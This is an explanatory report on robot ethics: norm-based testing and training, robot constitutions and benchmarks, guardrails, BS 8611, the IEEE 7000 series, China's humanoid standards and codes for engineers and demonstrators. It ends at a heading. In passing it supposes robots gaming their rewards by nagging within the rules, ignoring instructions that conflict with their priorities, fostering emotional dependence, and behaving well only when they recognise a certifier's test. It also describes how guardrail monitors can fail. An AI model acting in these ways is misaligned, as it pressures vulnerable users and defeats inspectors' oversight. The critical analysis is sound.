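A rule written for one robot may make no sense for another with wheels instead of legs. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018), from Örebro University in Sweden, addresses this with norms that mention no particular robot or place. It defines an institution as a set of roles, actions and objects, together with norms that connect them. In football, for example, a goalkeeper must defend the goal. Children in a meadow can play by deciding that two trees are the goalposts and that Tom is the goalkeeper. A team of robots can use the same institution by assigning its roles, actions and objects differently.

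The meaning of a norm is then the set of all possible sequences of events that comply with it. To check a robot, an inspector takes a recording of what happened and tests whether it belongs to that set. In the pill example, one norm could require a carer to withdraw the medicine after a refusal. The inspector could use that norm to test both a wheeled robot that puts the glass back on its tray and a humanoid that steps away with it.

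Compliance depends heavily on the mapping, though. If a maker decides that lowering the glass by ten centimetres counts as withdrawing it, the robot complies while still standing over the patient. The standard definition of "must" is also lenient, because the robot only has to start the required action at least once, even if the action fails. Tomic and colleagues note that a stricter version can require success. An outsider would therefore need to see the mapping and the definitions as well as the norms.

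In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019), the same researchers used norms to train a simulated robot, Robby, by reinforcement learning. Robby had to get a pack of batteries from a shop. The norms said that a buyer must take the chosen goods, pay at the till, and take the goods before paying. Software tracked whether Robby had fulfilled or violated each norm and calculated the reward from that. Robby earned 1 point for fulfilling all the norms and lost 0.0001 points per step. An attempt that used all 2,000 permitted steps lost only 0.2 points, so Robby still scored higher by buying the batteries slowly than by stealing them quickly. By contrast, the reward in the laundry and espresso training did not account for good manners.

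With three items in the shop, Robby learned to buy the batteries. With 13 items, it learned to do so in only one of ten training runs. The researchers then reduced its input from 162 numbers to 39 by describing in detail only the things the norms mentioned, and nearly every run succeeded. The trained robot could also buy a drill when the researchers switched the mapping from batteries to the drill.

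Next, the researchers moved what Robby had learned to a slower robot called Forky in a simulated factory yard. "Goods" now meant a box on a conveyor belt, and "paying" meant leaving the box at a hatch. Forky managed this in most attempts without further training, whereas a robot with no prior training made no significant progress in 4 million steps. In a harder version of the shop, where the buyer also had to leave by the door after paying, the researchers gave partial points for each norm and stopped giving them after a violation. Robby then made steady progress even with the full input, and did best with the reduced one. In a last experiment, two robots learned to act as buyer and seller at the same time.

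The results suggest that norms can be used to train a robot as well as to test it, and that a robot can carry them from one setting to another. But the experiments were all simulated, and picking up an item or paying took a single step. Robby also followed only one institution at a time, whereas in a real shop it would have to avoid bumping into people as well. Tomic and colleagues leave open whether anyone can list enough norms to cover every circumstance.

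### Robot constitutions

Robot constitutions take much less work because a model interprets them. In 2024, Google DeepMind used one in AutoRT, a system in which a language model proposed tasks for a fleet of robots. The model's instructions banned injuring people, a rule adapted from the laws in Isaac Asimov's fiction, and ruled out tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. As further safeguards, the robots stopped if the force on their joints passed a limit, and a supervisor with an off switch kept them in sight.

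Such broad rules suit robots collecting training data in an office, but a care robot that had to avoid tasks involving people could not bring anyone a pill. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, replaces hand-written laws with rules drawn from data. Models that handle text and images look at undesirable situations, propose rules against them, and summarise these into a constitution. Other automated steps then amend it, including one that uses counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a situation. For example, "never hand anyone a knife" is usually a good rule, but an amendment could make an exception for a cook who asks for one.

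The researchers built a set of questions, called the ASIMOV benchmark, to score constitutions. A model judges whether a behaviour is acceptable, and the alignment rate is the share of its judgements that match the benchmark's answers. The best generated constitution reached 84.3%, higher than the human-written ones and models with no constitution, though about one judgement in six was still wrong by the benchmark's standard. Automatic amendment could raise the scores of human-written constitutions too.

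Amending the rules also tended to make them more general. That may help a model with situations nobody foresaw, but it makes compliance harder to check. "Respect a person's refusal" covers far more than "put the pill away within two minutes", but two inspectors watching the same video could disagree about whether the robot obeyed it. A maker could use a constitution for ordinary situations and SLEEC rules for the few in which a mistake would be serious.

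### Missing cases, disobedient models and disputed answers

Nobody can write a rule for every case, as Townsend and colleagues acknowledge in their work on the dressing robot, quoting a similar remark by Alan Turing. They propose adding exceptions until another round brings no more confidence. Calinescu and colleagues list when to stop as an open problem. Circumstances also change after the robot is in use. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a patient who withdraws part of their consent to tracking while a system is monitoring their vital signs outdoors. The system's task requires monitoring that the patient no longer consents to, so the controller cannot proceed.

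Some conditions are also a matter of degree. The curtain rule depends on whether the user is "highly distressed", and people don't become highly distressed at a precise moment. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes writing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. This fits moods better than a yes-or-no condition does, but an inspector would then have to ask how the system arrived at a distress level of 0.6 and why that was too low to open the curtains.

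SLEEC rules also leave a less obvious gap. They tell a system how to respond to particular conditions but do not set its overall goals, as *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains. Suppose training has rewarded the care robot for every pill swallowed. After a refusal, it could put the pill away, as the rule requires, and then mention every ten minutes how worried the doctor would be, without breaking any rule. The check for harmful behaviour that the rules still allow could catch this only if somebody had listed nagging as a concern. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which develops a logical version of SLEEC, says that an ethical review of the whole system remains essential.

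Even a complete set of rules would achieve little if the robot ignored it. The models in the household scenes described earlier mostly failed to follow instructions that conflicted with their own priorities. A constitution has the same weakness, since a model may not act on it either.

One approach is to enforce the rules from outside the model. Calinescu and colleagues propose *guardrails*, separate programs that monitor what the robot perceives and decides and block any action that breaks a rule. Engineers can change a guardrail without retraining the robot, and an inspector can test it separately. But it still relies on the robot's perception. If a trained model wrongly detects an answer from the woman on the floor, the guardrail will follow its rule and block the call to a nurse. Guardrails work best on distinct acts such as a phone call. Continuous movement is harder to write rules for,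 though limits on distance or time would cover some of it.

Benchmark scores have a different weakness, because they depend on who decided the right answers. Suppose a benchmark has 100 scenes in which someone refuses a pill and the robot either offers it again or stops. Care staff and residents label the scenes separately and disagree on 30. A model that matches the staff's labels on 84 scenes could match the residents' on as few as 54 or as many as 86. A certifier or buyer who relied on the 84% score alone would not know how closely the model matched the residents' labels.

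Constitutions have the same problem when developers amend them to raise a score, because the amendments move the rules towards whatever the labellers thought. Better labelling can reveal a real disagreement between staff and residents, though it can't remove it. A maker could publish the score against each group's labels, along with the 30 disputed scenes, so that a nursing home could look at them before deciding which robot to buy.

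## Who writes the standards for robot ethics, and what do they require?

A nursing home could compare two robots in this way only if both makers had staged the same scenes and counted the same things, and neither maker has much reason to adopt its competitor's test. Standards bodies exist largely to solve this kind of problem. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) brings together national bodies such as the British Standards Institution (BSI). The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, publishes its own standards.

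In *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI*, the roboticist Alan Winfield notes that even toothbrushes have an ISO standard, and argues that every standard rests on some principle, if only that products should do no harm. An explicitly ethical standard, as he defines it, addresses a stated ethical concern and is meant to remove the harm, reduce it, or at least bring it to light. Winfield chaired the IEEE group that wrote one of these standards.

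### How a standard is made

A standard usually starts with a proposal. If enough members support it, a committee of volunteers writes a draft, the public comments on it, and the committee decides what to change. At ISO, the national members then vote. A text passes if at least two thirds of the members active in the committee approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes go against it. At the IEEE, at least 75% of the people who signed up to vote must return a ballot, and 75% of the votes must be in favour. ISO's members review each published standard at least every five years and decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw it.

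The history of BS 8611, a British guide to robot ethics, shows how long a standard can go without revision. BSI published the first edition, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), on 30 April 2016. Its committee issued a draft revision, *BS 8611. Robots and robotic devices* (2022), for comment on 31 October 2022, and BSI withdrew the first edition on 27 March 2023. The revision was fairly quick, but the first edition had stood for almost seven years, during which the methods for training robots changed a great deal.

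Winfield describes four ways a voluntary standard can gain force. A licensing authority can refuse a licence to any system that does not meet the standard. A government can write it into purchasing contracts, which affect a whole chain of suppliers. Professional bodies can press their members to behave ethically, and those members can press their employers. A firm may also comply because it expects customers to prefer compliant products.

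Standards can also become binding through legislation. Fosch Villaronga and Golia (2019) explain in *Robots, standards and the law* that states often find it cheaper to adopt rules an industry already uses than to write their own, and that abandoning an established standard later can be prohibitively expensive. A firm that ignores a common standard may also lose access to a market, which they think is often a more effective sanction than a legal one. A health service that bought thousands of care robots could therefore make a voluntary test for refusals close to compulsory with one clause in its contract.

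### BS 8611 and its list of hazards

Winfield calls BS 8611 almost certainly the world's first explicit ethical standard in robotics. In safety engineering, designers list whatever could cause harm, estimate the risk and reduce it. BS 8611 extends this method to *ethical hazards*, which are possible sources of psychological or social harm as well as physical harm. The guide lists 20 ethical hazards and risks in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal ones include deception, loss of trust, invasion of privacy, addiction and loss of employment.

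A trade-press account, *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), describes the first edition clause by clause. For each hazard, a table gives the risk, a way to reduce it and a way to check that the remedy works. One hazard is that a robot trusts a person when it should not, and the risk is "malign or inadequate human control". The remedy is to build in a model of appropriate human control, and the checks are software verification and expert advice. This entry fits the pill example well, since the robot must decide how far to trust the daughter who tells it to keep asking.

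The guide also sets a general standard that a robot's ethical risk should be no higher than the risk of a person doing the same thing. In the nursing home where staff always try at least twice, a robot that urged residents twice would presumably meet this standard. However, comparing a robot with one person doesn't account for the fact that the same model can run many robots and so affect many more people.

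BS 8611 already addressed learning in its 2016 edition, which sorted robots' learning into three classes called environmental, performance enhancement and strategy. It noted that robots that start out identical may come to act differently and pose different risks. It recommended that designers and operators have the means to identify such changes in each robot, which is necessary for limiting the changes but far from sufficient.

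The guide suggests six testing methods, including trials with users, software verification, and legal, economic and social assessment. It also describes independent "ethical verification" systems that monitor a robot's actions, similar to the guardrails of Calinescu and colleagues, and notes that several such monitors could conflict. The guide acknowledges that a proper check needs a precise ethical specification, which may be hard to obtain, and that different users may reach different verdicts on the same robot.

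A little evidence suggests that the method helps designers. In *RoboTed*, Winfield and Winkle (2020) assessed an imaginary smart teddy bear and found that thinking about ethical risks prompted changes to the design. *EHAZOP* (2024) describes a trial with an assistive robot called Ari. Participants took one function at a time, combined it with a prompt such as "more", and asked what could go wrong. Using that prompt for Ari's social function, they identified seven hazards. Most participants thought four of these could have come up without the method, and all thought the other three were unlikely to have done so. In one of those three, a user comes to prefer Ari to people who seem less concerned about her. The participants also found hazards missing from BS 8611, so a maker who checked only that list would overlook some. Neither exercise tested whether people fare better with robots assessed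 this way.

The guide has little force of its own. BSI publishes it as guidance, so a maker cannot claim to comply with it, and a buyer who wanted to rely on it would have to state in the contract what the maker must do. The 2023 edition (*Robots and robotic devices*, 2023) is still a guide, but it updates the table of hazards and two clauses, including the one on verification, to help users identify ethical risks.

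### The IEEE 7000 series

In April 2016, the same month BS 8611 appeared, the IEEE launched an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems. More than 1,000 volunteers in 13 committees wrote a discussion document covering over 100 issues. By the time Winfield's article appeared, 14 groups were drafting standards on topics the committees had proposed. Three of the resulting standards directly concern robots' values.

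IEEE 7000, published in 2021, sets out a process for identifying the values a product affects and turning them into requirements. The maker first describes how people will use the product and whom it will affect, including people who never bought it. It then consults these people or their representatives about what good and harm the product could do, how it could affect its users' character, and what duties it might breach. It groups the answers into values and ranks them with the approval of senior managers. For each important value, it writes requirements and designs the product to reduce the risk of not meeting them. Throughout, it keeps a record that links each requirement to the value behind it.

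For the care robot, residents might name freedom from pressure, while relatives might put health first. If the maker decides that the robot must accept a second refusal, its engineers must then train the robot to do so, for example by telling raters to count "offered twice, refusal recorded" as a success. IEEE 7000 can influence training more than BS 8611 because the requirements are set before the reward. But the maker decides whom to consult, and its managers approve the ranking of values. A firm could follow every step, rank health above freedom from pressure, and still sell a robot that keeps pressing residents after they refuse, though its records would at least show who made that choice.

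IEEE 7001, also dated 2021, concerns transparency, which Winfield defines as the possibility of finding out why a robot behaved as it did. It separates five groups with different needs: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each group, it defines levels from 0 to 5 that an assessor can test. On the scale for users, a manual with example situations earns level 1. At level 3, the user can ask the robot why it did what it just did. At level 4, the user can ask what it would do in a given situation, such as Winfield's example of the user forgetting to take her medicine.

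Investigators need logs of what happened before and during an incident, and certifiers need technical details and test results. The standard therefore affects what makers must store, but it does not set the robot's values. For example, a robot could clearly explain that it offered the pill a sixth time because its training had rewarded persistence. Winfield concedes that full transparency may be very hard to provide for neural networks and systems that keep learning.

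IEEE 7007, the third, is an *ontology*, a structured vocabulary that defines terms and the relations between them precisely enough for software to use. It covers norms and ethical principles, privacy, transparency and accountability, and the handling of ethical violations. Shared definitions make test results easier to compare. If one maker counts silence as consent and another counts it as refusal, their results mean different things even when the numbers match. A shared vocabulary helps people state a rule for training, but someone still has to decide what the rule should be.

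### ISO 13482 and the limits of physical safety

ISO 13482, published in 2014, is the main international standard for robots in homes. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), it covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people, and robots that carry people, but not toys or medical robots. The hazards it lists all concern safety rather than ethics, and include battery charging, the robot's motion, people's failure to notice the robot, and wrong autonomous decisions.

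The item on wrong decisions can cover a trained control model, but only where a decision could injure someone. A maker would have to consider that the robot might start lifting a user before she is ready, but not that it might wear her down with repeated offers of a pill, because that would not hurt her in the sense the standard uses. ISO's robotics committee has worked for several years on a revision whose draft title refers to service robots in general instead of personal care robots. Covering more kinds of robots would make the standard more useful, but it would still be a set of safety requirements.

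### China's programme

China's government is leading a more ambitious effort. In April 2025 the authorities approved the drafting of the country's first national standards for humanoid robots. The Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025) describes these as technical requirements for areas such as perception, planning and motion control. In August 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft plan for a whole system of standards. The targets for 2028 are at least 100 key standards and more than 200 companies applying them, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Most of the topics are technical, such as testing methods and ways to grade a robot's capabilities, but the plan also includes standards on ethical requirements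 and social-impact assessment. The public could comment on the draft from 25 August to 23 September.

On 2 December 2026 the ministry went further and proposed a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoids. Mandatory standards have legal force in China, so a maker could not sell a robot that failed this one. The proposal is one of nine. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the other eight cover electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording and the management of whole machines.

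The proposal is at an earlier stage than much of the news coverage suggests. Xinhua's Chinese-language report shows that the ministry is inviting comments from 3 to 9 December on its plan to draft the standard. People can object to the project or its outline, but they cannot yet comment on the final wording of any rule. Entre Líneas' *¿Hacer match con un androide?* (2026), a Mexican outlet's version of a CNN report, says that the ministry published draft rules. AiSeek's *China’s humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026), a machine-written news summary, gives each of the nine standards an 18-month development cycle, so the text would be finished in mid-2028 at the earliest.

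The outline already contains a fairly specific list of duties:

- A robot must keep indicating that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on.
- It must limit "excessive" emotional companionship and must not lead users into emotional dependence.
- Users must have a one-touch control that turns off its emotional mode.
- Before any intimate physical contact, the user must actively confirm that she agrees.
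- Handling personal data requires informed consent. The robot must protect private settings automatically, encrypt biometric data and delete stored data within set time limits.
- When an owner scraps the robot, its data must be destroyed irreversibly.
- Each robot must carry a unique, tamper-proof code, so that investigators can trace an incident to whoever is responsible.

The standard would also divide responsibilities among developers, manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers, and cover algorithms and social fairness. In June 2026, the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) announced some of the groundwork, a platform that can give each humanoid an identity lasting from manufacture to recycling. Separately, Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research,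 development* (2026) reports that the science ministry issued ethics guidelines for robot research on 30 November.

An inspector could check many of these duties on a finished robot by pressing the button or reading the code, but the duties on companionship and dependence concern what the robot has learned to say and do over weeks with the same person. A robot whose training rewarded long conversations might learn to sound hurt when its user wanted to stop, even if no engineer intended it. To enforce the ban, the drafters will have to define dependence, decide how much companionship is excessive, and perhaps require makers to disclose what they reward. Nothing on the published list deals directly with a refused pill. A robot that said "I'd be so sad if you fell ill" might breach the spirit of the rule on dependence, but whether it breached the rule itself would depend on wording that nobody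 has settled yet.

The ministry says no international organisation or foreign government has a comparable standard. BS 8611 has listed deception and addiction among its hazards since 2016, so the claim holds only for binding rules on humanoids. Nancy Dai, who studies people's interactions with AI at City University of Hong Kong, told CNN she found the initiative encouraging. She singled out consent to intimate contact, which has hardly come up in people's everyday dealings with AI.

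Three of the country's leading makers, UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot, are helping to draft the ethics standard. Makers are also prominent in the ministry's standards committee for humanoids. TechNode's *China unveils humanoid robot standards committee* (2025) reports that the 65 members the ministry proposed in November 2025 included academics and executives from Huawei, ZTE and XPeng. The chair is a ministry official, and four of the five deputy chairs, including the founder of Unitree and a co-founder of AgiBot, work for companies, according to MIIT's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026). The ministry's plan for setting up the committee called for industrial and technical experts from companies, research institutes and universities, but did not mention care workers, patients or their families.

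### Should private bodies write these rules?

Fosch Villaronga and Golia object to governing robots through standards alone. In their account, a law gets its authority from the recognised political process that produced it, so it binds everyone even if it is vague or rests on a factual mistake. Standards bodies are unelected and get their authority from expertise. When states rely on standards, they hand public functions to organisations they have limited influence over.

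Standards bodies consult widely and aim for consensus, but companies that make new technology have more influence because they usually hold the knowledge a committee needs and can afford to send people to its meetings for years. Consumer associations, human rights groups and the governments of poorer countries mostly cannot afford to. Once a standard dominates its field, the people who wrote it also have less need to justify themselves to those who were absent. Fosch Villaronga and Golia conclude that standards alone may not protect users well enough. Fosch Villaronga did the work at a research centre that Microsoft funds, so hostility to industry is unlikely to explain this view.

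Price also keeps some people from reading the standards. BSI charges £232 for BS 8611, up from £158 for the first edition in 2017. Standards New Zealand sells the same 30 pages as a single-user PDF, *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), for about NZ$516. A manufacturer can easily afford this, but a resident's daughter who wants to know which hazards the maker should have considered may well give up. The problem is more serious when a law relies on a standard, because people then have to pay to read rules that affect their legal position. The EU's Court of Justice recognised this in March 2024, when it ordered the European Commission to give access to four such standards, mostly on toy safety. Standards bodies can also choose not to charge, as the IEEE did in 2023 when it began to offer several of its AI ethics standards for free.

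The first argument for standards bodies is their expertise, and Fosch Villaronga and Golia accept much of it. They describe public rules as broad in their protection but often too abstract to apply. They say the European Parliament's resolution on robots of early 2017, which included the much-criticised idea of a special legal status for robots, lacked technical awareness. Standards bodies can also act faster. BSI published a usable guide about ten months before the resolution, which only asked the Commission to propose a law. Standards can also cross borders without a treaty. A maker whose shared model runs robots in Lyon and Osaka can apply one ISO standard in both places, and it has a reason to want one because common rules reduce its costs.

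Expertise deserves more weight on some questions than on others. Engineers at a robot company probably know better than any legislator how to test a charger or measure the force of a gripper. But they have no special knowledge of how often a robot may urge a woman to take her pill, and the residents in the nursing-home interviews arguably knew more about that. A single standard often covers both kinds of question. In the Chinese outline, encrypting biometric data is largely a technical matter, while limiting companionship requires a judgement about how people should live. The companies helping to draft that limit also have money at stake. According to AiSeek, UBTech this year presented lifelike robots that can display more than 20 emotional states.

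China's approach answers part of the objection, since a ministry decides which standards to make and gives them the force of law. It does less to change who takes part. A seven-day comment period favours organisations that already follow the ministry's notices, and a patients' group that hears about the proposal on the news may have only a few days to respond. Later stages should offer more opportunity, but the outline will already have determined much of what the standard covers.

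A public body could decide the contested questions, such as how many refusals a robot must accept, while a standards committee works out how to test compliance. This would combine the strengths of both. Makers already learn a good deal when they assess the impact of their robots, but most of that knowledge never reaches lawmakers. Fosch Villaronga and Golia propose collecting it in shared repositories as evidence for policy, which would help the public body make its decisions. If makers of care robots had to deposit their test results on refusals, a legislator could see how often the robots kept pressing people who had refused, and with what effect. Makers might be reluctant to hand over such results, so the law would probably have to require it.

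## What duties fall on the people who design and train robots?

A law of that kind would bind companies, but individual engineers, managers and demonstrators make the choices that shape a robot's behavior. Since 2010, researchers and public bodies have written several lists of duties for people who make robots. Nearly all are voluntary, and most were written before a large workforce began teaching robots by demonstration.

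### From the Principles of Robotics to the European Parliament

In September 2010, two British research councils brought together people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences to discuss how robots should enter society. The group began with Asimov's fictional laws and rejected them, mainly because they try to bind robots, when only the people who design and use robots can be responsible for them. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*, set out the five rules that the group wrote instead:

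- Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
- Humans are responsible for robots, and should design and operate them to comply with the law and with fundamental rights, including privacy.
- Designers should use processes that make robots safe and secure, as they would for other products.
- Designers should not use the illusion of emotions or intentions to exploit vulnerable users, and it should be clear that the robot is a machine.
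- It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The commentary on the second rule includes a case similar to the pill example, in which a robot collects information about a vulnerable person around the clock for her hospital. According to the commentary, designers should weigh the medical benefit against her right to control her own life, for instance by refusing treatment. They may also have to think ahead because a robot can learn and adapt, but users can make robots do things that no designer foresaw. On that view, the daughter who tells the robot to keep asking carries part of the responsibility.

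The group called its rules a living document, meant to inform debate. But Boden and colleagues republished them unchanged in 2016, five years after they first appeared online. In *Analysis of the EPSRC Principles of Robotics* (2017), Gning, Davis and colleagues argued that the rules overlap and may not be sufficient. The rules have probably had the most practical influence through the British guide BS 8611, which incorporates them.

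*A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession* (Riek and Howard, 2014) proposes rules for anyone whose work puts robots among people, including product managers and marketers as well as engineers. Its "prime directive" is to respect people's autonomy and their bodily and mental integrity. Under the code, a robot should, as far as feasible, treat people at least as respectfully as a human would.

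Fifteen more specific principles follow. Some are absolute, such as the duty to always respect people's emotional needs. Others require that a court be able to reconstruct the robot's decisions, or that designers consider how easily people become attached to robots. Riek and Howard worried that patients who bond with a therapeutic robot could end up worse off when the project ends, so they wanted researchers to plan for the robot's removal in advance.

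Five of the code's fifteen principles depend on "reasonable design objectives". For example, designers must provide a kill switch and seek users' consent, but only as far as those objectives allow. A company whose objective was to get users to take their pills reliably could argue that making the robot easy to dismiss would defeat the purpose, and under the code nobody has the job of ruling on that argument.

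Riek and Howard hoped that professional associations would endorse their code. Some of its wording later reappeared almost unchanged in a European Parliament resolution (2017), under which designers should build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" and users should respect human frailty.

The resolution's annex contains a voluntary code for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and "licences" for designers and users. The engineers' code starts from four principles familiar from medical ethics. Robots should act in people's best interests, robots should do no harm, people should be free to decide without coercion how they deal with a robot, and the benefits should be shared fairly. Engineers should also promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public.

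The committees would have had more leverage, because designers would have needed a committee's positive opinion before testing a robot in a real environment. Committees would also monitor projects until the end and consider withdrawing approval from unethical ones. They were to be independent of the research they reviewed and to include users of health or social services when a project concerned those services. For the care robot, a committee could have asked what reward the robot received when a resident refused a pill, before any resident met the robot.

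The licences were lists of instructions, and no body would have issued them or been able to revoke them. The European Commission did not have to follow the Parliament's proposals, but it had to give reasons if it refused, according to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for EU-wide liability rules* (2017). The EU never turned the licences into law, and in 2019 the Commission's expert group published ethics guidelines for AI in general. By then such documents were so common that PT-AI stopped adding entries to *Policy Documents & Institutions*, its list of notable ones, at the end of 2019.

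### China's guidelines on robot research

The guidelines that China's science ministry issued on 30 November 2026 are the most recent, and also the most specific about training. The AI subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee wrote them. As Xinhua reports, they rest on five principles:

- putting people first and improving their well-being
- safety and controllability, with human oversight
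- protection of privacy
- fairness and inclusiveness
- responsibility, so that someone is accountable for misconduct

In *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* (Liu, 2026), an article in *Science and Technology Daily*, Li Tao of Nankai University takes the first principle to mean that human safety comes before efficiency when the two conflict. He describes oversight as a practical ability to understand what a robot is doing, judge it and intervene.

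Some requirements apply to all intelligent robots, such as a visible sign that the robot is a robot and a way for people to pause or stop it. Stricter ones apply to robots for children, older people and people with disabilities, and to robots that offer emotional interaction. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026), developers of robots for vulnerable groups should assess the risks separately and guard against over-reliance, emotional manipulation and "improper inducement". For long-term companion robots, developers should assess how attached users may become and how hard users would find it to stop, and provide a way to end the relationship. They must not optimise for longer use or stronger attachment.

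A reward for long conversations would clearly break that ban. But an engineer who rewarded high user ratings might produce much the same robot, because attached users may well give higher ratings. Reviewers would therefore have to examine how the trained robot behaves as well as what its developers chose to optimise. The ban would still let developers reward a robot when its user takes their pills, although the clause on inducement might limit how the robot gets the user to take them.

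The guidelines also cover robots that keep learning and adapting their behaviour. Developers should pay close attention to how this learning affects human supervision, and keep the robot's behaviour within what people can supervise and correct. They should set up a dedicated oversight mechanism that specifies which decisions the robot may take alone and when a person has to confirm. A care robot might be free to choose when to offer the pill but need a nurse's approval before trying a new way of persuading someone.

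When a robot gets a major technical update, new functions, more autonomy or a new setting, its developers should reassess the risks, seek a new ethics review if necessary, and keep records. This is sensible but may miss gradual change. If a company retrains its shared model every night, each update may be minor, but after three months the robots could handle refusals quite differently.

All of this is advisory. *People's Daily* (2026) reports that the guidelines are a reference for research institutions and researchers, as were the subcommittee's 2024 guidelines on brain-computer interfaces. Ignoring them would not bring the consequences of failing the mandatory standard that another ministry proposed two days later. Still, China's trial measures on ethics review (2023) require organisations to set up a review committee if their AI research involves ethically sensitive areas, and such a committee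 could use the guidelines as its checklist. Gong Ke, a member of the subcommittee, told *Science and Technology Daily* that developers should make their work traceable and auditable, that review committees should get better at following projects over time, and that researchers should take ethics training.

### The people who do the teaching

Many demonstrators in China work in large training centres. The China Daily (2026) describes a centre in Beijing where nearly 200 people in headsets steer 100 humanoids through everyday tasks, such as taking a medicine bottle from a cabinet. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025) lists elderly care among the centre's training settings. The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* reports that China had 30 or more such centres at the end of 2025, while eWeek's *China Opens 'Robot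 Schools' to Prepare Humanoids for Work, Home Tasks* reports over 40 with state backing.

Robot trainers are often young. Xinhua's *Robot "teachers" preparing China's humanoids for real-world jobs* (2026) profiles Chen Wenhai, 23, who makes coffee in a motion-capture suit while a robot copies him. Xinhua's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026) describes a centre where 40 trainers, whose average age is just over 20, produce more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day. That is about 500 per trainer, or roughly one a minute over an eight-hour shift. The work is monotonous. A project leader quoted by eWeek says trainers may repeat one action tens of thousands of times, and Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026) reports that graduates in Wuhan spend long hours steering robots that wipe tables and fold clothes.

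Other workers record their own movements without a robot. The Standard reports that Chinese companies recruit them through social media and pay around 20 yuan (about $3) an hour. *These Indian Workers Are Teaching Robots How to Be Human* (Pereira, 2026) reports that workers in India earn about 250 rupees an hour for doing household chores with a camera on. None of these reports mentions any required qualification or any training in how to treat a patient.

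At the Wuhan centre, staff review, clean and annotate the recordings before a model learns from them. This stage can also affect a robot's values. If the task is "give medication", a reviewer in a hurry may discard a recording in which someone refuses a pill and the robot puts it away. After a few hundred such decisions, the model would have hardly any examples of a robot accepting a refusal, even if every trainer had acted properly.

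The codes barely cover these workers. Boden and colleagues wrote for designers, builders and users. Riek and Howard's list of practitioners extends to marketing but does not mention demonstrators. They discuss remote operators, but mainly because someone talking to the robot may not realise that a person is controlling it. China's guidelines are for institutions and researchers. According to the newspaper *Xinmin Evening News* (2025), separate Chinese measures on AI ethics make staff qualifications one of five things reviewers should examine. Reviewers could interpret this to include the qualifications of trainers.

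In a paragraph on liability, the European Parliament held that a trainer's responsibility should increase with the length of a robot's training and its capacity to learn, and that courts should distinguish trained skills from those the robot learned by itself. This is reasonable if "trainer" means the company. Read literally, it would make a temporary worker paid 20 yuan an hour more responsible with every shift, even though that worker chose neither the task nor the definition of success. The duty belongs with whoever gives the instructions. A code could require less of workers who demonstrate tasks, such as reporting an instruction that seems wrong, provided they can do so without losing their jobs.

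### Do codes change what people do?

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and updated it in 2018. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code affects decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine being a company's new lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were central to the company's culture. The rest read that the ACM code was central to it, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 short cases, most of them based on real dilemmas, and either chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

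Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers in any of the 11 cases. One case resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars reduced their emissions only when their software detected an inspection. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not. A robot maker could likewise train a care robot to accept a first refusal only when it recognised a certifier's staged test.

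The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than its main result suggests. The comparison group had also read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general statement rather than with no statement at all. Participants only reported what they would do, and reading a code once is different from working under it for years. A larger sample might also have revealed a small effect. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions where a code existed, and two that found no effect.

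Knowing about a real scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case would have written the cheating software, but 12 of the other 44 would have. The students who knew about the case may already have been more conscientious, since nobody assigned them to learn about it. If the effect is real, spending an hour on an actual case of a robot bullying a patient might influence an engineer's behavior more than a list of principles.

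Later research points to a gap between codes and daily work. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025) draws on interviews with seven practitioners and a survey of 51. It found that organisations do not put ethical guidelines into practice well enough, and that practitioners lack concrete procedures for doing so. These findings rest on practitioners' own accounts, and they don't show whether better procedures would change anyone's decisions. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argues that engineers get little systematic education in ethics and have little power to act on it. Engineers at Volkswagen objected to their managers but did not go to the authorities.

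### What licensed professions have

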